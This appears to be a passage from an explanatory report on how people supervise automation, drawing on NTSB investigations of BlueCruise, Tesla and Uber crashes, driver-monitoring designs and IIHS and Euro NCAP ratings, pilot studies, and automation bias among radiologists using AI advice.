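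In Williston and two later cases, in Culver City, California, and Delray Beach, Florida, the driver didn't respond, and investigators inferred disengagement because an attentive driver would have had time to react to such an obvious hazard. But a driver who does nothing may have seen the hazard and been waiting for the car to brake, like those who crashed on the Swedish test track. Without a record of the driver's gaze, investigators can't easily distinguish that driver from one who was looking away. The two failures need different remedies, because an alert can bring a driver's eyes back to the road but doesn't correct a mistaken belief about what the car will do.

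The San Antonio record is much better on this point because it shows that the driver was looking at the screen for four of the last five seconds. Investigators did not have to infer his inattention from the crash itself. In Philadelphia, they had a gaze record but needed the photograph to interpret it.

### Can investigators rely on what drivers say?

A crash in Katy, Texas, shows why investigators need a car's data before they blame its automation. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street and crashed into a house at more than 70 mph, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* noted that local authorities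 at first reported that the system was engaged when the car hit the house.

NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reported, in preliminary findings from the car's data, that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator pedal to 100%. A Tesla executive had said the same in June, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*. The driver was right that he had switched the system on, but it was no longer controlling the car's speed. The finding doesn't explain why he pressed the pedal.

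The drivers in the BlueCruise crashes left the car in control, whereas the Tesla driver in Katy intervened and sent the car down the street at more than twice the 30 mph limit. An investigator with only his statement might have attributed the crash to a failure of the automation or a failure to supervise it.

Two drivers in BlueCruise crashes also gave accounts that the evidence contradicted. The San Antonio driver told Ford he had definitely been paying attention to the road, though he admitted he might have glanced at the screen. The Philadelphia driver estimated her speed at no more than 64 mph.

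Independent witnesses can be wrong too. In the NTSB's preliminary account, the woman in the Cruze said the Honda's tail and hazard lights were off. But police video taken after the crash showed the lights on and the hazard light flashing. Investigators also found a stretched filament in one of the bulbs. A glowing filament stretches when something hits the car hard, so either a brake light or a parking light was on at impact.

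Carmakers hold much of the evidence that could settle such disagreements. The NTSB needed Ford's help to retrieve and decrypt the BlueCruise data. It said that without that help, neither its investigators nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on. US rules don't require carmakers to record that information.

### What crash investigations can't measure

A good investigation can establish how a particular crash happened, but not how often drivers fail to supervise, because investigators only examine trips that ended in a crash. They don't examine trips in which a distracted driver looked up from the screen in time to brake.

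The same problem makes it hard to judge how much distraction adds to the risk. Suppose drivers are distracted for a third of the time they use partial automation, about the figure for one of the Volvo groups. Even if distraction had no effect on crashes, there would be a one in nine chance that two randomly chosen crashes both involved distracted drivers. The details of the San Antonio crash are better evidence than the count of two, because they show how the driver spent the time available for stopping looking at the screen.

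Investigators can't rerun a crash with the automation off. The NTSB can report that the San Antonio driver looked at the screen while BlueCruise was steering, but not where he would have looked on the same road if he had been steering himself. The field studies provide better evidence on that question, but they include few or no crashes.

Official counts don't measure how many crashes the technology caused. Carmakers must report certain crashes to NHTSA if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash, so the figures can include crashes in which the driver overrode the system a few seconds beforehand. According to Associated Press, NHTSA has also opened 46 special investigations over the past decade into crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance or self-driving technology, but that total includes the Katy crash.

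Other crashes never appear in the figures. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when its staff saw the driver's post on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB a month after it happened. The data its cars routinely sent back did not show whether the airbags had gone off.

Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes under the rule and Ford reported 35. The NTSB doubted that differences between the systems could explain such a large gap. Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes from data its cars sent, so it probably finds many crashes that other companies miss. A company with more reports may have a more dangerous system, more miles driven with the system on, or a better way to detect crashes.

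## Which designs keep drivers attentive?

The Fords in San Antonio and Philadelphia both had a camera aimed at the driver's face, and both alerted the driver to look at the road in the 30 seconds before the crash. The alerts didn't prevent either crash. Carmakers can try to improve the driver monitoring system, the sensors and software that infer from the driver's gaze, head position or hands whether the driver is paying attention. They can also design the assistance so that the driver keeps taking part in the driving.

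### How a car infers attention

A steering-torque sensor measures the turning force on the steering wheel. If it registers too little force for several seconds, the software treats the driver's hands as off the wheel and issues a warning. The sensor doesn't measure where the driver is looking, so a driver can keep one hand on the wheel and read a phone in the other without triggering the warning. It also isn't very good at detecting hands. A driver holding the wheel lightly on a straight road may apply almost no force, and a weight fixed to the wheel may apply enough to prevent the warning. According to NTSB, IIHS tests whether such a weight can defeat the system.

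A driver-facing camera provides more direct evidence. Software estimates where the driver's head and eyes are pointing and assigns that direction to a zone. On the 2022 Mach-E, the zones included the windscreen, instrument panel, central screen, side windows and footwells. Only looking toward the windscreen counted as attentive.

Some drivers turn their heads to look at something, while others move only their eyes. Euro NCAP, an organisation that rates the safety of new cars in Europe, calls these "owl" and "lizard" movements. A camera system that can track the head but has lost the eyes will miss lizard movements. Very dark sunglasses, a hat or a hand at the top of the wheel can block the camera's view. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) allows monitoring to fail in those conditions, provided the car informs the driver within ten seconds.

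Even with a clear view, the camera measures only the direction of the gaze. It would have classed as attentive nearly all the drivers on the Swedish test track who looked straight at an obstacle and hit it. Ford also did not design its camera system to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. Its separate drowsiness function relies on changes in how the driver steers, so it works only while the driver is steering and not when lane centring is on.

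### From a reminder to a lockout

Most systems start with a mild alert and add stronger ones if the driver doesn't respond. On the 2022 Mach-E, the first alert came after the driver had looked away continuously for five seconds. The car showed a message on the instrument panel and also sounded a chime if the driver wasn't looking at the panel. A driver who kept looking at the panel got the chime three seconds later. The car then added a continuous sound and an alert that the driver could feel. If the driver still didn't respond, it braked to 10 km/h, or to a standstill if it couldn't detect the lane lines.

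After stopping the car, the version of Tesla's Autopilot that IIHS studied also switched off and stayed unavailable for the rest of the trip, which is known as a lockout.

These steps suit different drivers. A chime may be enough for someone reading a message, who can look up at once. Someone who has fallen asleep or become ill may not respond to any sound, so the car has to slow down by itself. The lockout penalizes inattentive drivers by taking away the convenience of the system. Drivers who ignore the alerts can expect this penalty within a minute or so, whereas they may keep looking away from the road for years without crashing.

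A reminder can shorten a long glance away from the road, but it may come too late if a hazard was already close when the driver looked down.

### The two flaws in Ford's system

Ford's five-second timer restarted as soon as the camera registered a glance at the road lasting at least 0.2 seconds. Each of the San Antonio driver's last three glances was long enough to restart it, and the system classified him with medium to high confidence as attentive throughout the last five seconds.

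A system can instead add up the time the driver spends looking away. Euro NCAP's standard definition of repeated short distractions is a total of ten seconds looking away within any 30-second period. According to the NTSB, a driver has to look at the road for two seconds to clear the total. The table compares this rule with Ford's for three invented drivers, each starting from zero.

| Where the driver looks | Share of 30 seconds spent looking away | Ford's resetting timer | Ten seconds in total, cleared by a two-second look at the road |
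|---|---|---|---|
| Away for 6 s, then at the road | 20% | Alert after 5 s | No alert |
| Away for 4 s, at the road for 0.5 s, and so on | About 89% | No alert | Alert after 11 s |
| Away for 1.5 s, at the road for 3 s, and so on | About a third | No alert | No alert |

The second driver is by far the most dangerous, but the resetting timer never alerts them. The accumulating timer alerts them partway through the third look away, after 10 seconds of looking away (4 + 4 + 2) and two half-second looks at the road. It misses the first driver, so a car also needs a limit on single long looks. The total has to clear at some point, because without the two-second rule, the third driver, who regularly checks the navigation screen but mostly watches the road, would get an alert after 28 seconds.

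An accumulating timer might not have prevented the San Antonio crash. The car's second alert came eight seconds before impact, and there is no record of where the driver looked during the next three seconds. If he had looked away for five seconds before that alert, then kept glancing up as briefly as he did at the end, a timer that started when he first looked away would have reached ten seconds about two seconds before impact, too late to stop. If he had been dividing his attention this way since the earlier alert, the warning would have come much sooner. If he looked at the road for two full seconds after the second alert, the timer might have given no further warning.

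The second flaw is that the system counted looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel, where the Philadelphia driver was probably holding one, as looking through the windscreen. In a re-enactment, the NTSB recorded the zone that the system assigned to a man's gaze as he sat in a parked Mach-E and looked in turn at a phone and at markers on and below the windscreen. The system made the same error whether he held the phone upright or sideways. When he looked at the top of the wheel without a phone there, the system correctly put his gaze in the instrument zone.

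The camera sits on the steering column, so it couldn't capture the phone above it. More precise eye tracking wouldn't be enough by itself, because the phone and the road behind it lie in almost the same direction. The car would also need to detect the phone. The NTSB has asked Ford to correct both flaws in its new vehicles.

BlueCruise also let drivers look away for just as long before alerting them when driving became harder. The Philadelphia crash happened in a work zone with narrowed lanes and little room at the side, where the alert timing was the same as on an open motorway.

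### What drivers learn from alerts

Researchers from IIHS and MIT's AgeLab followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, which then monitored drivers only through the torque sensor. The first reminder was an icon of hands on a wheel, a flashing blue light and a written instruction to turn the wheel slightly. Drivers could clear it by turning the wheel, tapping the indicator stalk or moving a dial on the wheel.

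The drivers received 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. They responded to the first reminder within about three seconds on average, and only 72 warnings, less than 2%, escalated. Alerts are therefore very good at producing some response. The lockout is harder to judge because ten of the 14 drivers never experienced one. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the penalty evidently didn't deter that person.

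About half of the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect it. Some of those drivers may have been distracted. But a driver who is already holding the wheel and watching the road learns from such a warning only to turn the wheel slightly.

Between the first and fourth weeks, first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations fell by 64%. The drivers were letting the car remind them more often and responding before the warning grew stronger. They also did more secondary tasks, looked away more and had both hands off the wheel more often during the alerts and in the ten seconds before and after them. They let go of the wheel again sooner as they gained experience with the system.

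IIHS accepts that the effect on safety is hard to measure. Each alert was shorter by the end, and a short lapse is usually safer than a long one. But if lapses are frequent enough, the moments of attention between them may be too short to be useful. The study had no group driving without reminders, so it can't show how distracted people would have become without them. With only 14 drivers, it also can't show how common each pattern is among Tesla owners.

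The findings show that drivers can learn to nudge the wheel while inattentive, so a nudge is not a reliable sign of attention. A camera-based system should encourage a better habit because it requires the driver to look towards the road. However, a driver could learn Ford's five-second limit just as these drivers learned Tesla's timing, and Ford's system accepted a look too brief to take in the traffic.

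### How IIHS rates the safeguards

IIHS began rating these protections in March 2024. It rated one of 14 systems acceptable (Lexus's Teammate), two marginal and 11 poor (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024). The table shows the main requirements in four of the five areas tested and how many systems met all of them.

| Area | Main requirements | Systems that met them all |
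|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Detect a covered camera or face, a driver looking down, and hands that are off the wheel or, in hands-free systems, holding something | 0 |
| Attention reminders | Two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, then a third kind or an emergency slowdown within 20 | 4 |
| Emergency procedure | Start slowing within 35 seconds, send a call for help and lock the driver out for the rest of the drive | 1 |
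| Safety features | Work only with the seat belt fastened and both automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention switched on | 3 |

The fifth area is driver involvement. The driver should start or confirm every lane change, and lane centring should stay on when the driver steers within the lane.

When a test driver deliberately looked away from the road while holding a phone-sized foam block in both hands, the Lexus system gave audible and visual alerts after four seconds and began an emergency slowdown after 16. Seven other systems did not give both kinds of alert within the first 15 seconds. The Mercedes had no driver-facing camera, and the BMW didn't react when the testers covered its camera.

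General Motors' Super Cruise was the only system that met all the emergency requirements, and it also met those for reminders and safety features, but IIHS still rated it marginal. It was one of two systems that changed lanes without driver input, and one of three that switched off lane centring whenever the driver steered.

Ford's results show that a system can do well in these tests and still miss a common kind of distraction. Both Ford systems met all the requirements for reminders and nearly met those for monitoring, although IIHS rated the Mach-E poor overall. But a test where the driver looks away continuously doesn't show that a glance of 0.2 seconds can restart the timer. The ratings also cover safeguards rather than driving performance, and IIHS doesn't test how well ACC responds to a stopped car.

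The 2024 grades may no longer describe the cars on sale. The tested Teslas ran software from before a December 2023 recall, and IIHS expected other carmakers to improve their systems quickly, in some cases with a simple software update. IIHS announced no new round of safeguard ratings from mid-May to late October 2026. IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* requires a system to monitor both the driver's gaze and hand position to earn a good rating.

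### What Euro NCAP rewards

Driver monitoring has been worth 25 points in Euro NCAP's safety rating since the start of 2026, whereas drowsiness and distraction alerts used to be worth two, according to Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four-pronged shake-up*. To earn full marks, a car must warn both a driver who has looked away for three to four seconds and one whose short glances add up. At 30 m/s, a car travels 90 to 120 m in three to four seconds, compared with 300 m in the ten seconds that IIHS allows.

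Euro NCAP also requires a faster response to an unresponsive driver than IIHS does. It lets a car classify the driver as unresponsive if they don't look back at the road within three seconds of a distraction warning, or if their eyes stay closed for at least six seconds. The car must then begin an emergency manoeuvre within five seconds of the start of a separate warning phase. IIHS allows up to 35 seconds of inattention before the car starts to slow.

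The Euro NCAP protocol has two gaps relevant to the Ford crashes. It tests for phones in the lap, on the dashboard and in several places around the wheel, but for phones in front of the windscreen, it excludes the central part of the driver's view. A car could therefore pass and still fail to detect a phone held directly between the driver and the road, much as the NTSB's test driver held his. The protocol also lets a carmaker suppress distraction warnings for the rest of a journey once the driver has acknowledged the first, provided the car also responds to distraction in other ways.

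That protocol applies to driving in general. Euro NCAP grades partial automation separately, under Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026). One part of the grade compares how much help the car provides with how well it keeps the driver involved, and the lower score counts:

assistance competence = the lower of vehicle assistance and driver engagement

If a car scores 90 out of 100 for its assistance and 60 for driver engagement, its overall score is the lower one, 60. Better automation won't raise that score until the carmaker also does more to involve the driver. This rule gives carmakers a reason to avoid the risky combination described in the laboratory studies, a very capable system with an idle supervisor.

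The driver engagement score has four equally weighted parts: information for buyers, displays that show what the system is doing, driver monitoring, and "driving collaboration". The last part covers how much force the driver needs to override the steering and how the system responds. A car that offers partial automation but earns less than half the marks for either monitoring or collaboration gets no points for driver monitoring in its main safety rating.

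### Letting the driver steer too

Some lane-centring systems switch off as soon as the driver steers. Others accept small corrections and stay on, which is called cooperative steering. A driver passing a wide lorry, for example, might steer a little to the left. If this switches the system off and the driver has to reactivate it, the driver may learn to leave the wheel alone.

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports a survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used their partial automation systems. Ford's and Nissan's systems allow cooperative steering, which means the driver can steer while the system stays on. Tesla's Autopilot switches off when the driver steers, and the driver has to restart it. General Motors' Super Cruise can resume by itself, but only after the driver has moved back to the centre of the lane and stopped steering.

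The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's position in a car of the make they owned. One video showed a clear road. In another, the car passed a pickup towing a trailer whose wheels were touching the lane line. In a third, the pickup and trailer weaved in and out of their lane before the car passed them. The table compares the answers of owners with cooperative systems and other owners.

| Scene | Would steer to one side of the lane | Would keep both hands off the wheel |
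|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 36% more likely | Similar |
| Steady pickup on the line | 26% more likely | 40% less likely |
| Weaving pickup | 29% more likely | 48% less likely |

These are relative differences, so "48% less likely" could mean a drop from 60% of owners to 31%, or from 10% to 5%. IIHS also showed people a video and asked what they would do, but did not observe them driving. Someone who knows that a survey is about a weaving trailer may be quicker to grab the wheel than someone who has been on the motorway for an hour.

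The answers still make some alternative explanations less likely. Each group included owners of one hands-free system and one that required hands on the wheel, so hands-free driving alone doesn't easily explain the difference. The two groups also gave similar answers about their hands on a clear road and differed only when there was a reason to intervene. But the comparison covers just four brands, which also differ in their displays, alerts and customers.

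Most owners thought that their system would stay on if they steered within the lane, including many whose system would not. So if cooperative steering did cause the difference, it probably did so more through habit than through drivers' understanding of the design. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggested that having to reactivate a system repeatedly may make drivers less willing to intervene, though she said there could be many other reasons.

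Cooperative steering didn't help in the BlueCruise crashes. Ford's system let drivers make small corrections but didn't require them to steer. The San Antonio driver wasn't touching the wheel, and the Philadelphia driver appeared to be resting her forearms on it.

Shared steering goes further by making the driver part of normal lane keeping. A simplified rule for the force that the car applies is:

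steering force = stiffness × distance from the lane centre

Suppose a car has a stiffness of 5 newton-metres (N·m, a unit of turning force) for each metre off centre. The driver can hold it 30 cm to one side with 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 N·m. At a stiffness of 20, this takes 6 N·m, and the driver has to push hard against the steering. But the softer setting keeps the car less precisely centred. If a side wind has the effect of 1 N·m at the wheel, the car settles 20 cm off centre at the softer setting and 5 cm at the stiffer one.

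That imprecision may be useful. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024), whose work NTSB cites, reported that systems which yield more easily to the driver keep the car less precisely centred in its lane but keep drivers more engaged. Drivers can feel that the car isn't steering perfectly, which discourages them from leaving everything to it. A drift of 20 cm within the lane is harmless, unlike a missed hazard. Only systems that require hands on the wheel offer this benefit.

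Drivers who have to help steer need to look at the road, so shared steering gives them a reason to look up that doesn't depend on a camera or a chime. But it also leaves them with some of the work that buyers hoped to avoid, and they can steer well and still miss a hazard far ahead.

### When the person drives and the machine watches

Designers can also reverse the usual roles, so that the person steers and controls the speed while the machine monitors continuously and steps in when the person makes a mistake. The machine then does the waiting for rare events, which people do badly, and the driver keeps practising. Automatic emergency braking works this way, as do systems that steer a drifting car back into its lane. In some cars, the accelerator also pushes back against the driver's foot when the car exceeds the speed limit.

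A driver monitoring system can make this kind of supervision more selective. Euro NCAP gives points to cars that warn or brake for a possible collision at least 0.2 seconds earlier when the driver is distracted. The car has to switch to the earlier timing within one second of the driver looking away, well before it would issue a distraction warning.

Braking a fifth of a second later can make a large difference. A car at 33 m/s travels 6.6 m in that time. If it would otherwise have just stopped short of an obstacle by braking at 7 m/s², the delay means it hits the obstacle at about 35 km/h.

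The adjustment makes sense because the machine's misses do more harm when the driver is distracted. Suppose a crash does 1,000 units of harm and an attentive driver would catch 80% of the hazards that the machine misses. Each miss then does 200 units of harm on average. If a distracted driver would catch only 10%, the average rises to 900, and it becomes worth accepting more false alarms to avoid a miss. When the driver is watching the road, the car can act less readily. Euro NCAP's protocol similarly allows lane-keeping interventions to become less sensitive, or stop altogether, when the driver is attentive and unimpaired.

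People may reject a machine that corrects them too often. Euro NCAP therefore requires that switching off monitoring take more than a single quick press of a button. It also puts some pressure on carmakers to avoid needless alerts. Under its *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), assessors drive each car on the road and may withhold the points for monitoring if they find serious problems with how acceptable the system is to drivers.

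An automated system can still miss hazards when it is monitoring the road and the driver is steering. The sensors on the Philadelphia Ford detected the stopped car too late to help. They would have done no better if the driver had been steering, but the driver would at least have had to look where the car was going.

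## Do trained professionals supervise automation better than ordinary drivers?

Employers can choose the people who supervise automation, train them, pay them to watch and dismiss those who don't, while carmakers have little say over who buys their cars. Airlines go further than most employers, assigning monitoring duties to the two pilots on each airliner and requiring both to pass regular simulator checks. Pilots also usually have more time to respond than drivers, because a cruising aircraft has few obstacles nearby. If selection, training, pay and procedure can make people good supervisors, pilots are the group most likely to show it.

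### What pilots think about while the autopilot flies

Casner and Schooler (2014), in *Thoughts in Flight*, asked what pilots do with the attention that automation frees. Eighteen pilots flew a simulated arrival at New York's JFK airport, using the automation as they saw fit (Werfelman, 2014, *What Were They Thinking*). With more automation, the pilots thought more about the flight as a whole but did not think more about unrelated matters, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Are commercial airliners too automated?* However, their minds were more likely to wander when the flight was going smoothly and the automation required nothing from them.

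A second experiment found a clearer effect. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had flown an average of 17,844 hours, in a simulator. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something else.

| How the pilots flew | Share of thoughts unrelated to the flight |
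|---|---|
| On autopilot | 20.0% |
| By hand, following a display that shows which control movements to make | 11.7% |
| By hand, from the basic instruments | 6.9% |

The JFK pilots chose their own level of automation, which may have hidden this effect. They could have done more of the flying themselves whenever they noticed their attention slipping.

*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that in general studies of mind wandering, people's thoughts are off the task between 24% and 60% of the time. The pilots' minds wandered less often, but the tasks and methods differ, and asking pilots about their thoughts every two minutes also reminds them to concentrate.

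### Which skills pilots keep

Bainbridge expected operators to lose both physical skill and knowledge if they stopped using them. Casner and colleagues found that the pilots had kept more of their physical skill than their knowledge. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying by hand without the guidance display, yet the group mostly stayed on course when flying that way. On the simulated arrival, they missed 15% of their assigned speeds and 10% of their assigned altitudes without autopilot or the display, compared with 8% and 2% on autopilot, though the differences weren't statistically reliable. Casner told Inside Science that hand-flying skills are like riding a bike, whereas cognitive skills require a person to stop and think.

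The pilots had much more trouble when they had to navigate with radio beacons instead of the flight management computer, which normally tracks the route. None of them practised this, even occasionally. They could still tune the equipment, but many lost track of where they were or what came next. Three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six failed to fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

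The experimenters also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the warnings that would normally announce them.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude |
| Heading indicator was wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 6 strayed from their heading |
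| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 set off the stall warning, 8 of them at least four times |

These pilots detected nearly every problem but were worse at diagnosing and responding to it, so a test of detection alone would have overstated how well they handled the faults. The third fault was the hardest because no cockpit instrument showed the correct speed.

Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often (0.76). The researchers suggest that pilots who don't follow what the automation is doing lose the skills it replaces. That is plausible, but with 16 pilots the first correlation could reasonably be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Nobody measured the same pilots' skills earlier in their careers, so less able pilots may instead have let their minds wander more.

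The evidence that training helps is weak. Seven of the pilots said their airline's regular training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the three faults no better than the others did. The researchers suggest that airlines may rehearse a few familiar failures, which doesn't prepare pilots for unfamiliar ones.

Physical skill may also fade more than this small study suggests. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Their accuracy differed significantly between groups with different amounts of practice and training.

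### What a second pilot adds

In the 747 experiment, the copilot worked for the researchers and had been told not to point out problems or suggest solutions. A real colleague might have noticed that the two altimeters disagreed. The results therefore show what individual pilots had forgotten, but not how safely a normal crew would have flown.

Two pilots who keep watch independently will seldom miss the same problem, but pilots in the same cockpit can be distracted by the same thing. In 2009, the pilots of Northwest Flight 188 were both talking and using their laptops, so the second pilot provided almost no check on the first. They flew past their destination and did not respond to air traffic control. Plane & Pilot's *Monitoring What's Going On* reports that the NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to monitor the aircraft because of distractions.

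Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, argued that diligence, distraction and daydreaming can all lead people to miss things in a practical monitoring task. UC Santa Barbara's account, *Mission Impossible?*, went further and said that people are unlikely to get better at watching computers work, however carefully employers select or train them. That is too pessimistic as a general rule. The 747 pilots noticed almost every instrument fault without a warning, although they were actively flying and knew they were being tested.

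### The Uber crash in Tempe

Uber's self-driving division tested its cars on public roads with a paid operator in the driver's seat. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of them, a modified Volvo XC90, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and the system, keep her hands hovering over the wheel, and take over in an emergency. The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

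| Time before impact | What the system did | Where the operator looked |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Down, since about 6 s before impact |
| 5.2–2.7 s | Switched between "other" and "vehicle" | Down |
| 2.6 s | Classified her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Down |
| 1.5 s | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer round her | Down |
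| 1.2 s | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second | Down, then at the road from about 1 s |
| 0.2 s | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | At the road |
| 0.02 s | Gave up control when the operator turned the wheel | At the road |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The system first detected her when she was about 107 m away, and the car could have stopped in about 28 m by braking at 7 m/s². But each time the system reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking across the road. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to handle pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The company trained its operators to watch for them, so the operator was left with a task that the engineers had not automated.

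Uber also chose the one-second delay deliberately because, like Ford, it worried about braking for false alarms. Its engineers left emergencies to the operator, but the car gave no alert when the delay began. If braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent a collision, the car would only slow gradually, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. Takeover times in simulators suggest that some attentive people would have needed more than two seconds, but even late braking would have reduced the speed of impact.

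### What the operator was doing, and what Uber had removed

Vasquez had completed a three-week training programme and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. She had received a performance award a few months earlier. The NTSB ruled out inexperience, fatigue and impairment as factors, although nobody tested her for alcohol or drugs.

Video from inside the car shows that she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road. Streaming service records show that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction.

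Uber had removed or weakened several safeguards that could have compensated for a distracted operator:

- Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people. Uber then gave both jobs to one operator, after a new tablet had made it simpler to record events.
- The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched them off in autonomous mode. The two sets of radar could interfere with each other, and the brakes couldn't prioritise between conflicting commands.
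- A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash.

Volvo simulated the crash with its own systems switched on, using 20 variations of how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in a good result. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, staged a similar test with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided it or slowed significantly.

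Other operators besides Vasquez used their phones. In the 11 months to February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine of them, so training and the threat of dismissal had not stopped the behaviour. We can't tell from these cases how common it was, because Uber usually checked the video only after someone reported a possible violation.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and blamed all three on the company's poor safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

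The NTSB called the distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It seems more deliberate than a gradual loss of vigilance, because the programme was already streaming before the car reached a public road. But the operator could have learned from 73 trips on the same route that looking away was safe, as private drivers do from uneventful trips.

In July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Prosecutors had charged her with negligent homicide but declined to charge Uber. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on her company phone while the television programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial tested that account against the NTSB's.

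Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash with two people in each car. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. If the operator looked away for several seconds, a new camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. The company also cut the top speed to 25 mph and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. Because it made these changes together, nobody can tell how much each one helped.

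### When experts receive wrong advice

People supervising automation can make omission errors, where they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and commission errors, where they follow the machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it. Skitka's students made both. To avoid omission errors, people have to keep searching without a prompt. They can avoid commission errors by checking only what the machine has pointed out, but they need enough knowledge and confidence to overrule it.

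Researchers have tested radiologists, who are experts in the task itself, for commission errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with and once without a commercial AI product that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery of the brain). In half of the scans, the AI had marked something harmless.

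| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right advice → wrong advice | Harmless spots rated "certainly not an aneurysm": without AI → with a false AI mark |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% → 19.8% | 63% → 23% |
| Moderate | 81.3% → 24.8% | 60% → 47% |
| Most | 82.3% → 45.5% | 63% → 63% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but it fully protected readers only in the aneurysm study, where the most experienced group had three specialists. All three also treated patients' blood vessels directly, so they may have been unusually good at recognising a harmless loop or branch.

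Some of the radiologists' wrong ratings may have differed from the AI's suggestions, so the mammogram figures don't mean that they accepted wrong advice four times out of five. The figures also compare wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap may be due to correct suggestions improving the ratings. The AI was also a poor one, wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Still, even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the advice was wrong.

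Other research suggests the problem extends beyond these two tasks. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites experiments in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice when reading chest X-rays, even after being warned that the system was unreliable. According to *Black Box Warning*, clinicians in another study accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment.

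Readers are sometimes right to change their minds after seeing AI output. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists sometimes changed a mammogram rating because the AI pointed out something they had overlooked. About as often, they changed it because they trusted the AI more than themselves. In the aneurysm study, the least experienced readers found 69% of the real aneurysms on their own and all of them with AI. But with AI they also recommended follow-up scans for 21 of 30 harmless findings, up from nine without it.

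Experts may not always overrule the machine when they disagree with it. Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel they had to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. Accountability can therefore encourage commission errors if people expect more blame for ignoring the machine than for following it. Some people make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, which *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* calls algorithmic aversion.

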